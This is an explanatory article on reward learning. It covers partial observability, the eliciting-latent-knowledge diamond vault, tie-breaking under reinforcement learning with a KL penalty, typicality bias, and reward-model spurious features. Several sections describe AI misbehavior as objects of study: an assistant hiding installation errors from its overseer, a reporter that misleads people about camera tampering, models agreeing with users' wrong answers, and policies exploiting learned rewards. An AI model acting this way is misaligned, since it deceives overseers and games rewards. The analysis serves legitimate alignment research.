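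Noisy comparisons fall outside the theorem. An overseer who compares a run with an upright cup to one with a tipped cup reveals how much worse the tipped cup is, whatever the odds. But comparisons don't determine the rewards of moves that were impossible in training. If the door from the hall back to the dock was locked throughout training, Reward 2 could assign 0 to that move instead of −10 and still fit all the comparisons of complete runs. Once someone unlocks the door, circling between dock and hall earns 9 on every lap, for a return of 9 / (1 − 0.81), or about 47, compared with 9 for going through the hall to the goal. Skalse and colleagues observe that the learned reward will mostly depend on the learning algorithm's inductive bias when the training and deployment environments have very different reachable states.

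Data from several environments can narrow the options. A learner given the cup's average reward on both tables, 7 and 4, could solve two equations for the two unknown values, 10 and −20.

### Overseers who see only part of what happens

All these results assume that the overseer sees the whole run. Lang and colleagues drop this assumption. Their overseer reads a log, forms a belief about what happened, and compares logs by the average return under that belief. Ordinary RLHF can then reward hidden failures, as in the driver example. Lang and colleagues also ask whether a learner could work out the true return if it knew exactly what the overseer would believe on reading each log.

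Sometimes it can't. If G is the true return, another return function G̃ produces the same comparisons whenever

G̃ = G + G′ + c,

where c is a constant and G′ is a change that meets two conditions. The overseer's average of G′ must be zero for every log, and G′ must come from rewards attached to individual states. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such changes the ambiguity.

In the driver example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had turned off error messages. Suppose success is worth 10 and the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the messages were off. If we add 40 to the value of success with messages off and subtract 10 from the value of success with messages on, the average change is 0.2 × 40 − 0.8 × 10 = 0, so every comparison stays the same.

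The best policy changes under the altered values. Suppose half of all installations succeed, a visible failure is worth −5, and a hidden one is worth −6. Keeping messages on is truly worth 2.5 on average, and turning them off is worth 2. With the altered values, these become −2.5 and 22, so a policy trained on them will always turn messages off. Potential shaping changes only how the reward is divided among the steps of a run, but here the return itself remains uncertain even when the overseer's beliefs are known perfectly.

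In another of their examples, the ratings leave no ambiguity. An assistant can install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation produces the same log as no attempt, because neither prints a message. But every state in a run without an attempt also appears in runs the overseer can identify with certainty, and the ratings of those runs determine its value. Suppose that value is 0. If an overseer who sees the ambiguous log thinks installation is 50% likely and values the log at 2.5, then a successful installation must be worth 5, since 2.5 is the average of 0 and 5.

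Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated overseers in four settings. Ordinary RLHF never found the best policy, while a version that accounted for the overseer's beliefs found it in three. Some ambiguity remained in the setting where this version failed and in one where it succeeded. The researchers attributed that success to luck, but all ten training runs in that setting ended with the same policy, so some regular feature of the procedure probably broke the tie.

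The approach requires someone to write down the evaluator's beliefs about entire sequences of events, which is unrealistic outside toy examples. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. If an evaluator approves of a clip while wrongly believing that the ball was grasped, a learner with a model of that belief can attribute the approval to grasping.

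Whether this removes the ambiguity depends on how varied the evaluator's beliefs are. Suppose an evaluator values a grasp at 6 and a smooth motion at 2, but always believes that both are present or both absent. The learner can then infer only the total of 8, and values of 2 for the grasp and 6 for the smooth motion would fit the ratings equally well. One clip in which the evaluator believes there was a grasp but no smooth motion is enough to separate the two values. The belief doesn't have to be true, as long as the learner knows what it is. Lang and Forré propose using the internal representations of large AI models to approximate people's features, but their work is theoretical and does not test this.

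### The two reporters

An overseer who can't see what happened could perhaps ask the AI system. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines this idea with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A model predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose predicted video looks good to people. A plan that stops a thief and a plan that tampers with the camera can lead to the same video, but the model must somehow represent the tampering to predict the video correctly. The developers therefore add a reporter, a part of the network that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there, and train it on cases simple enough for people to answer with confidence.

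At least two reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator reads the answer from the prediction model's own representation of the world. For example, if that model records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and converts it into a phrase like "inside the vault". The human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the video. In the simple cases people are right, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. Their answers differ when a plan fools people.

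In the coin game, designers who noticed the problem could move the coin and reward the right behavior. Here, though, the direct translator and the human simulator differ exactly when people would give the wrong label. Mistakes in the training data therefore make training favor the simulator. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 training questions, the direct translator disagrees with 20 labels and the simulator with none.

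The argument leaves open whether training would produce the human simulator. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for any plausible case in which a training method fails, and they consider it plausible at first sight that direct translation would be the more natural solution. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* says the AI might choose between the two for inscrutable reasons or at random.

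Several proposals try to make training favor the translator. Designers could penalize reporters that work with many different prediction models, since a human simulator needs only the video and the plan and so should work with many, whereas a translator is tied to one. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. A human simulator would escape this penalty if it first checked whether it was attached to the expected model and gave inconsistent answers if it wasn't. *Two challenges for ELK* raises the separate difficulty of telling a model's beliefs apart from its other representations. A model might represent the diamond as safe only because it is tracking what a guard thinks, and a reporter that translated this representation accurately would still mislead people.

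In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried a related remedy on real language models. They added a description of the evaluator to each training example, then described a better evaluator when using the model. In one experiment, they trained a model on political articles written from four partisan viewpoints, with each article labeled by viewpoint. When they asked the model for unbiased writing, an automated grader rated 64.8% of the results even-handed, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels. The model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

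The other experiment is more like the case of the two reporters. A model sees a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and judges whether the answer is correct. It earns 1 for rejecting a wrong answer and s for accepting one, where s varies from 0.5 to 1.5 with how suggestible the evaluator is. If those values are spread evenly, s averages 1, so without labels, telling the truth and always agreeing with the user earn the same base reward on average. Training on this tie barely changed how often the model wrongly agreed, from 47.4% before training to 47.9% after.

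The average rate fell to 21.6% when labels gave the evaluator's level of suggestibility and the evaluator described at the end was strict. This problem is easier than the vault because truthful answers earned more reward whenever s was below 1, and the labels identified those cases. Even so, only six of the nine training runs learned to respond strongly to the label. The other three, which differed from those six only in their seed, kept the starting model's tendency to agree.

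## Which behavior does reinforcement learning choose when rewards are exactly equal?

In the addition experiment, training on a tie left the model about as likely to agree with the user as before. If ties always had this effect, designers could predict how a model would behave after training from how it behaved before. Theory supports this effect under some conditions, but under others training strengthens whatever leaning the model already had.

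Exact ties are most common in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method for training language models on mathematics and programming. A program checks each answer and gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Two correct solutions to the same problem therefore earn the same reward, whereas a reward model would usually score them slightly differently.

### Expected reward alone does not choose

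With rewards of 0 and 1, a policy's expected reward J is the probability that it produces a valid output. Suppose there are five possible outputs and the first three are valid. A policy that always produces the first output has a J of 1, and so does a policy that produces the three valid outputs equally often or in any other proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) points out that the objective is flat across this set of policies. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that each of them is a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so a learner that reaches one stays there. The policy it reaches depends on any other terms in the objective and on the path that training takes.

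### How a KL penalty breaks the tie

The usual extra term is the KL penalty. With π(y) for the policy's probability of output y and π₀(y) for the reference policy's, the full objective is

Σ π(y)R(y) − beta × Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise this total. The derivative with respect to π(y), which is R(y) − beta × (ln[π(y)/π₀(y)] + 1), must therefore be the same for every output. Solving for π(y) gives

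π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(R(y)/beta) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short version of this standard derivation. For any two outputs A and B, Z cancels and

ln[π*(A)/π*(B)] = ln[π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + [R(A) − R(B)]/beta.

If A and B have equal rewards, the last term is zero whatever beta is, so the two outputs keep exactly the probability ratio they had in the reference policy. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) emphasize this in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. In one of their simulations, one correct answer was 15 times as likely as another both before and after training. Swapping the two policies inside the KL divergence changes the formula for the best policy, but tied outputs still keep their ratio.

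Dymetman's example has five outputs, and the first three are valid. The table adds the best policy at two values of beta.

| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 (invalid) | Output 5 (invalid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Best policy, beta = 1 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Best policy, beta = 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
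| Limit as beta approaches 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering beta moves probability from the invalid outputs to the valid ones, but output 2 is 2.2 times as likely as output 1 in every row. Dymetman calls the last row the filtered model, which is the distribution you get by sampling from the reference policy and discarding every invalid output.

Among policies that produce only valid outputs, the filtered model is the closest to the reference policy. Every probability it keeps is double the original, so its KL divergence from the reference policy is ln 2, or 0.693. A policy that always produces output 1 has a divergence of ln(1/0.10), or 2.303. With beta at 0.1, the reward minus the KL penalty is 1 − 0.069 = 0.931 for the filtered model and 1 − 0.230 = 0.770 for the single-output policy. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) extends the result to policies that sometimes fail. For example, among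 policies that succeed 90% of the time, the closest one keeps the reference probability ratios among the valid outputs and among the invalid ones.

However, the penalty only weakly preserves the ratio. Splitting probability evenly among the three valid outputs gives a KL divergence of 0.745, only slightly more than the filtered model's 0.693. With beta at 0.1, the even split lowers the penalized reward by only 0.005, and this difference shrinks in proportion to beta. A slight disturbance elsewhere in training could outweigh it.

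### Is this mode collapse?

GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the usual objective produces mode collapse by design. If the reference policy gives one correct answer much less often than the others, the best possible policy will too, and lowering beta does not help. This would happen even with perfect optimization, so poor exploration isn't the cause. Changing the rewards does help, and GX-Chen and colleagues propose a way to do so.

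Beta does affect the choice when rewards differ. In another of their simulations, one group of outputs had a reward of 0.75 and a log probability of about −4.05 under the reference policy, and a second group had a reward of 1 and a log probability of about −5.95. The ratio formula makes the two groups equally likely when beta is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The simulated policy did favor the first group when beta was 0.15 and the second when beta was 0.10.

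When rewards are equal, any imbalance among valid outputs was already there before training. The filtered model in Dymetman's example is no more concentrated among valid outputs than the reference policy, and it makes each of them more likely, so it can't explain why a trained model would stop finding correct answers that the reference policy found. Dymetman cites several reports of such losses, in which trained models answer more questions correctly on the first attempt but sometimes solve fewer problems than the reference policy when given many attempts. Either the trained policies are not the best policies for their objective, or the losses occur on problems outside the training set, where a neglected method would have worked.

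### When the policy cannot represent the filtered model

The formula for the best policy assumes that the policy can be any distribution. A real network can represent only some distributions, and the filtered model may not be one of them. If it isn't, the learner must trade validity against closeness to the reference policy, and a small beta gives nearly all the weight to validity.

Dymetman compares two imperfect policies for the five-output example. The first produces valid outputs 93% of the time, in the reference proportions. The second produces valid outputs 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on output 3. Their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.44 and 1.22. The second policy's reward is 0.05 higher and its penalty is 0.78 × beta larger, so it has the higher total whenever beta is below about 0.064.

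Highly concentrated policies are also easy for a language model to represent. To produce the same answer every time, it only has to learn which word comes next at each point. Reproducing the filtered model would require adjusting the probabilities at every point where valid answers diverge. Dymetman therefore expects a small beta to push training toward a few outputs, though this is a qualitative prediction, not a theorem.

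In a toy experiment, a policy generated sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence was valid if its first and last symbols matched, so nine of the 27 possible sequences were valid. The policy had to choose the third symbol based only on the second, so it could not check the first. With beta at 0.2, training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222, whereas the filtered model puts about 49% on the other six valid sequences. With beta at 0.1, training put 97% on 000 alone.

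Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated reference policies. With beta at 0.02, the trained policies were valid 99.6% of the time on average, but turning one of them into the filtered model would have required moving 70% of its probability. Other policies of the same restricted kind would have required moving only 36%. But the restricted policies that best covered the filtered model, as measured by KL divergence, were valid only 43% of the time.

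The restriction explains only part of the collapse. To be valid every time, this kind of policy must use each middle symbol after only one first symbol, so it can produce at most three valid sequences, one for each middle symbol. But it can still represent any mixture of 000, 111 and 222, and the mixture in the reference proportions is closer to the reference policy than 000 alone. The final narrowing from three sequences to one must therefore come from the path that training took. Dymetman reports a related result for a policy that could represent the filtered model exactly. That policy also collapsed when beta was small, and starting from a policy already trained with a moderate beta greatly reduced the collapse.

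### RL's Razor

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that even without it, reinforcement learning favors solutions close to the starting policy. They were studying catastrophic forgetting, the loss of old skills when a model learns a new task. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce supplied answers.

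In their most controlled test, ParityMNIST, a small network sees a handwritten digit and must name any digit of the same parity, so 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are equally correct answers to a picture of a 4. The researchers first trained the network on this task and on recognizing items of clothing, with 500 images of each. They then trained it further on digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. In reinforcement learning, the network earned the same reward for any digit of the right parity. In one version of supervised fine-tuning, it had to answer 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one.

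Reinforcement learning reached high accuracy with less forgetting. Across both methods and many training settings, a simple curve based on the KL divergence between the starting and trained networks on the digit task accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's weights accounted for at most 58%.

The pattern also appeared in larger models, again with no KL penalty. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a robot policy, to pick up a can, and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning improved performance on the new task while barely changing performance on the old ones, which supervised fine-tuning reduced much more. KL divergence tracked forgetting less closely in the language models, with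 an R² of 0.71.

To find the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on the chemistry questions. Two methods trained the model on its own current answers, and two used answers supplied in advance. One method in each pair also penalized wrong answers. Training on the model's own answers kept it closer to the starting policy, while penalizing wrong answers made little difference. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting to training on the model's own answers.

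Later work disputes how far the link to forgetting extends. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) studied models that learn from another model's output probabilities and found that the learning rate predicted forgetting better than whether they trained on their own answers. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the old policy on a new task protects old skills only if the new data resemble the old. Neither paper shows which of several tied answers a model will favor.

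For each image in ParityMNIST, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfectly accurate policy closest to the starting network. Suppose the starting network, shown a 4, gives each even digit a probability of 0.18 and each odd digit 0.02. The closest accurate policy gives each even digit 0.20, for a KL divergence of ln(1/0.9), or 0.105. Always answering 0 is equally accurate, but its divergence is ln(1/0.18), or 1.715. Supervised fine-tuning on answers from these closest policies caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning probably stopped short of the closest solution, although it came nearer than training on arbitrary labels.

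### The theorem and its conditions

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove the stronger result that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the policy closest to the starting policy among all those that always succeed. If the policy can represent any distribution, the closest one is the filtered model.

The proof treats each update as two complete steps. The learner first forms a target by removing the failures from its current policy and rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It then fits the policy to this target as closely as it can, and repeats. In Dymetman's example, the target after one round is (0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0, 0), and a policy that can match it exactly stops changing once it does.

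The theorem requires a finite set of outputs and rewards of 0 or 1. The available policies must form an exponential family, meaning log probabilities are linear in the parameters apart from a normalizing term. Each fit must be exact, or the errors over all rounds must add up to a finite total. Every output must have some probability, and the family must contain a policy that always succeeds. Read literally, these last two conditions conflict when some outputs are invalid, because a policy that gives every output some probability will sometimes fail, so the result can then hold only as a limit. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks generally do not form an exponential family.

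### Small steps favor the likelier output

The assumption that matters most for ties is that the policy fits the target completely. Ordinary training instead takes one small step toward the target, draws new outputs from the changed policy, and calculates a new target from them.

The effect is easiest to see in a softmax policy, which gives each output i a score zᵢ and makes its probability pᵢ proportional to exp(zᵢ). The gradient of expected reward with respect to each score is

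dJ/dzᵢ = pᵢ(rᵢ − J),

where rᵢ is the reward of output i. For a valid output this is pᵢ(1 − J). The log ratio of two valid outputs is the difference between their scores, so under small gradient steps it changes at the rate

(p₁ − p₂)(1 − J).

This is positive whenever output 1 is more likely than output 2, so output 1's lead grows. In Dymetman's example, J starts at 0.5, and the log ratio of output 2 to output 1 initially rises at a rate of (0.22 − 0.10) × 0.5 = 0.06.

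This happens because each step raises a valid output's score in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. Each new target comes from the current policy, so it includes the distortion from earlier steps. If the learner kept fitting the original target, later steps would correct that distortion.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) solves these equations exactly. It studies GRPO, a widely used algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt and divides the differences in reward by their standard deviation. The division changes the speed of learning but not the path. For Dymetman's example, the solution gives the following shares of the valid outputs.

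| Expected reward | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (start) | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.90 | 11% | 57% | 32% |
| 0.99 | 4% | 79% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 94% | 5% |

The ranking of the valid outputs by probability never changes during training. Rad and colleagues prove that if one of them starts out as the likeliest, it eventually gets all the probability. Much of this concentration happens late, when the policy is already nearly always right, so a designer who watches only the success rate would see little sign of it. Progress also slows near the end, because the factor 1 − J approaches zero. A run that stops at 90% success will have only partly concentrated on one output.

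Lochab and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation with 20 outputs, three of them correct, trained with GRPO and no KL penalty. The initial probabilities of the correct outputs were in the ratio 4:2:1 in one set of runs and 1.5:1.2:1 in another. The correct output that started out most likely became dominant in all five runs of each set, so even a modest initial lead was enough. On a scale where 0 means all the probability is on one correct output and 100% means it is split evenly among the three, the final policies scored about 16% in the first set and 32% in the second. If the correct outputs start exactly level, the formula predicts no drift, and which one becomes dominant depends on chance in sampling.

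The natural gradient removes this drift. It measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change, not by how much the scores change. The score of output i then rises at the rate rᵢ − J, without the factor pᵢ. The scores of all valid outputs rise at the same rate, 1 − J, so the ratios between their probabilities stay constant. In the example, the valid shares would stay at 20%, 44% and 36% in every row of the table. Rad and colleagues show that maximizing reward minus a KL penalty at each step has the same effect if the penalty measures the distance from the previous step's policy. In this case, preserving the ratios doesn't require a penalty for moving away from the original reference policy.

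The drift also depends on how the tied outputs' reward compares with the average. If two outputs with probabilities p₁ and p₂ share a reward r, the plain gradient changes their log ratio at the rate (p₁ − p₂)(r − J), where J is the policy's average reward. Outputs that tie at a below-average reward become more even, because the gradient pushes the likelier one down faster. If every output has the same reward, r equals J and the probabilities don't change. This may explain the result of the addition experiment, where the truthful and the agreeable answer earned the same on average and the policy had no worse behavior to move away from.

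### When each account applies

With a KL penalty toward the reference policy, the best policy keeps the reference policy's ratio between equally rewarded outputs, and a flexible policy trained for long enough should approach it. With plain gradient steps, this can take very long. The push on each output is proportional to its probability, so once an output has become rare, the penalty restores it only gradually. This is a likely reason for the collapse Dymetman saw even when the policy could represent the filtered model. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity declines continuously without a penalty, and that a penalty preserves some of it but lowers training accuracy.

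Without a penalty, the theorem behind RL's Razor describes learners that fit each target completely, and the natural gradient reaches the same ratios in small steps. The drift formula describes a softmax policy that takes small plain-gradient steps, which is closer to common practice, but it gives every output its own score. In a language model, all outputs share the same weights, so making one solution more likely can also change the probabilities of others. Neither account therefore applies exactly to language models.

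The forgetting experiments are compatible with both accounts. In Dymetman's example, a policy that has collapsed onto output 2, the reference policy's favorite, has a KL divergence of 1.51, more than twice the filtered model's 0.69 but well below the 2.30 of a policy trained always to give output 1. A learner can therefore lose most of its variety and still end up closer to its starting point than one trained on arbitrary answers. To tell the two accounts apart in a real model, researchers would have to track the shares of different correct answers during training, as Lochab and colleagues did in their simulation.

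## How does a learned reward model separate behaviors that people rate as equal?

A reward model seldom gives two behaviors exactly the same reward, unlike a program that checks mathematics. It computes each score to many decimal places, so two jokes that people enjoy equally might score 2.03 and 1.93, and the optimization that follows treats this gap like any other difference in reward.

If the reference policy produces both jokes equally often, the best policy under a KL penalty produces the higher-scoring one exp(gap/beta) times as often as the other. With a gap of 0.1 and a beta of 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the ratio is e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With a beta of 0.1, it would be only 2.7. A real training run would stop long before the ratio got as large as e¹⁰⁰, but the objective pushes in that direction.

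Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 0.1 means that a rater would choose the higher-scoring joke 52.5% of the time. Distinguishing such a rater from an indifferent one would take about 1,500 votes on the same two jokes. At the optimum, the learner therefore almost always chooses the higher-scoring joke, even though the preference is too slight for most datasets to detect. At this beta, the two scores would have to be within 0.0007 of each other to keep either joke from becoming more than twice as likely as the other.

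*RewardBench 2* (2025), a set of tests for reward models, has a part called Ties for prompts with several correct answers. It checks that every correct answer scores higher than every wrong one, and that the margin between right and wrong is larger than the spread among the correct answers. Scores of 2.0 and 1.9 for two correct answers and 0 for a wrong one would pass. But with a beta of 0.001, the best policy would still almost never give the answer that scored 1.9.

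### Raters' taste for familiar text

Some gaps start with the raters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people favor text that feels familiar and predictable, a habit they call typicality bias, and that it breaks ties when many answers are equally good. They measure how typical an answer is by the probability that a base model, a language model trained only to continue text, gives it. If the base model is also the reference policy π₀, the learned reward is

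r(y) = r_true(y) + alpha × ln π₀(y),

where r_true(y) is the real usefulness of answer y and alpha is the strength of the bias.

To estimate alpha, they used HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and tested whether typicality predicted which answer raters found more helpful. Alpha was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. When two answers differed in typicality by one standard deviation, the more typical one had about a 59% chance of being rated more helpful.

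Part of this effect could reflect real differences in quality, because two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more predictable. Zhang and colleagues checked four other datasets with five base models. The preferred answer was the more probable one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs, depending on the dataset and model. They could not match most of these pairs for correctness, and GPT-4 had labeled one of the datasets. The effect was weakest for human judgments of summaries.

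Putting the biased reward into the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp([r_true(y) + alpha × ln π₀(y)] / beta) = π₀(y)^(1 + alpha/beta) × exp(r_true(y)/beta),

because exp(alpha × ln π₀(y)/beta) is π₀(y) raised to the power alpha/beta. Among equally useful answers the last factor is constant. The best policy therefore raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + alpha/beta and rescales them. Suppose the reference policy tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and alpha is 0.05.

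| | Exponent | Joke A | Joke B | Joke C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No typicality bias, any beta | 1 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| beta = 0.1 | 1.5 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| beta = 0.01 | 6 | 95% | 4% | 0.4% |

With even a slight typicality bias, lowering beta concentrates the policy on the answer that was already most common.

The fitted value of 0.57 must be rescaled before it is used in this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average log probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. If two 200-token answers differ by 0.1 per token, they differ by 20 in total. The fitted weight implies a score gap of 0.57 × 0.1 = 0.057, whereas multiplying 0.57 by the total would give 11.4. For answers of this length, the matching alpha is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives an exponent of 1.03 at a beta of 0.1 and 3.85 at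 a beta of 0.001. Alpha also depends on the rating scale, so multiplying all scores by ten makes it ten times larger. The effect of typicality bias may therefore vary greatly between training runs.

More ratings will not remove a bias that raters share. If half the raters choose the familiar joke 55% of the time and the other half choose it 45% of the time, the votes balance. If all of them choose it 55% of the time, the fitted reward gap approaches ln(0.55/0.45), or 0.20, and extra votes only make that estimate more precise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) makes the same argument about raters who work under the same stressful conditions. It proposes tests for such a shift but has no data yet.

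### Does the reward explain why models repeat themselves?

Typicality bias predicts narrow output, which is common. Zhang and colleagues show a model that answered five requests for a coffee joke with the same pun about coffee getting mugged. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when several options should have been equally likely, models gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, and in some cases that option was over a million times as likely as an alternative. The paper traces the problem to instruction tuning but does not separate the reward model's effect from the rest of that training.

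The evidence on where the narrowing happens is mixed. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which diversity survived supervised fine-tuning but fell during direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. This fits an explanation based on raters' habits. But the paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced one model's tendency to write about a man named Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. A model can learn such a habit by imitation, regardless of what raters prefer.

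A model's answers can be more or less varied than people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured how often two answers from a model match and divided this by how often two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's. For example, if people split evenly between two options, two people's answers match half the time. If a model splits 90/10, two of its answers match 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82), for a ratio of 1.64. On three opinion surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and the fourth was closer to 1. On programming problems, where they compared the structure of programs, two models were too narrow and two too varied, with medians from 0.74 to 1.64.

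Fine-tuning on human answers moved the medians toward 1 from above and below. After about 3,000 examples, all four models stayed within 10% of the human level on the surveys, although one had first become much narrower. Low diversity is therefore not built into language models. But supervised fine-tuning shows a model how often people give each answer, and a reward model's scores do not. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of preference data would remove narrowing caused by the preference objective itself.

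### Features that accompany preferred answers

A reward model can also learn to give higher scores for a feature that merely tends to come with good answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, excessive agreement with the user, and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Because both versions had been rewritten, the language model's other habits were less likely to affect the comparison. For each feature, people judged 100 pairs, with three votes per pair, and four reward models trained on the same public data scored them.

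The models favored the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. People liked the lists too. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority of raters on more than half the pairs. This rate is hard to interpret by itself, because if raters were indifferent and their majority was a coin flip, any reward model would disagree with it half the time. The correlations are clearer. Averaged over the five features, having more of the feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. People were close to indifferent, with a mild dislike of the features, while the reward model consistently favored them.

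In 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one of two answers used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%. If a reward model attributed this small imbalance entirely to the jargon, jargon would add ln(0.544/0.456) = 0.18 to the reward, and with beta at 0.1 the best policy would multiply the odds of the jargon-filled version by 5.8. A reward model that faithfully reproduced its training data could thus lead to far more jargon than raters asked for, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that real reward models also exaggerate the imbalance.

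As a remedy, they also tried adding training pairs where the rejected answer had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement with raters fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness and jargon but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists, which people had liked about as much as the reward models did. The method assumes that designers know which features to discourage, and it can overcorrect when raters like one of them.

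### Reward models that differ only by chance

Two reward models trained on the same comparisons can score tied answers differently. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) gave the classic demonstration in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on new comparisons from the same source. On judgments of summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

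When reward models each picked the best of 16 candidate answers, two models with different pretraining seeds chose different answers more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining seed were more alike, and larger models did not close the gap. Part of how a reward model breaks ties is therefore set before it learns from any human judgments. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement, especially with a weak KL penalty, because it moved the policy toward answers unlike those people had compared.

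One way to reduce the gap between tied answers is to use an ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models. If the gap varies across models with a standard deviation of 0.22, as it did for the two replies about a running routine, and the errors are independent, averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.22/√5, or 0.098. With beta at 0.1, a gap of one standard deviation then makes one answer 2.7 times as likely as the other, compared with nine times for a single model. With beta at 0.001, the ratio is still about e⁹⁸.

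Ensembles did help. Under a larger reward model, the summaries selected by ensembles with different pretraining seeds scored higher than the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, and 85.3% for single models. Later researchers have looked for designs that need less computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles whose members share one network and differ only in their last layer or in small sets of added weights. These members also share pretraining, so the ensembles lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in this experiment.

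Averaging an ensemble of reward models cannot remove errors that all its members share. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant for helpfulness, the share of its answers with lists rose to about 50%, both with the full ensemble and with three of its five members used individually. In the human comparisons, only about 8% of answers had lists, and the share was the same for preferred and rejected answers. Training on summarization doubled the length of the summaries, though the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models tend to make the same mistakes on text far from their training data. The members shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the human comparisons, and any of these could be responsible.

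### Accurate for the wrong reason

Causal confusion occurs when a model relies on something that is only correlated with what it should track. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, studied it in three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. They had a program label 52,326 pairs of trajectories using the true reward, trained a reward model on those labels, and then trained a policy on the learned reward.

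| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success when trained on true reward | Success when trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

The reinforcement learning had worked as intended. In the reaching task, the failing policy received an average learned reward of 45.0, while the successful one received only 3.4. The failing policy folded the arm and spun it. Faster joint speeds were associated with slightly higher rewards in the training data, and spinning moved the joints far faster than anything in that data.

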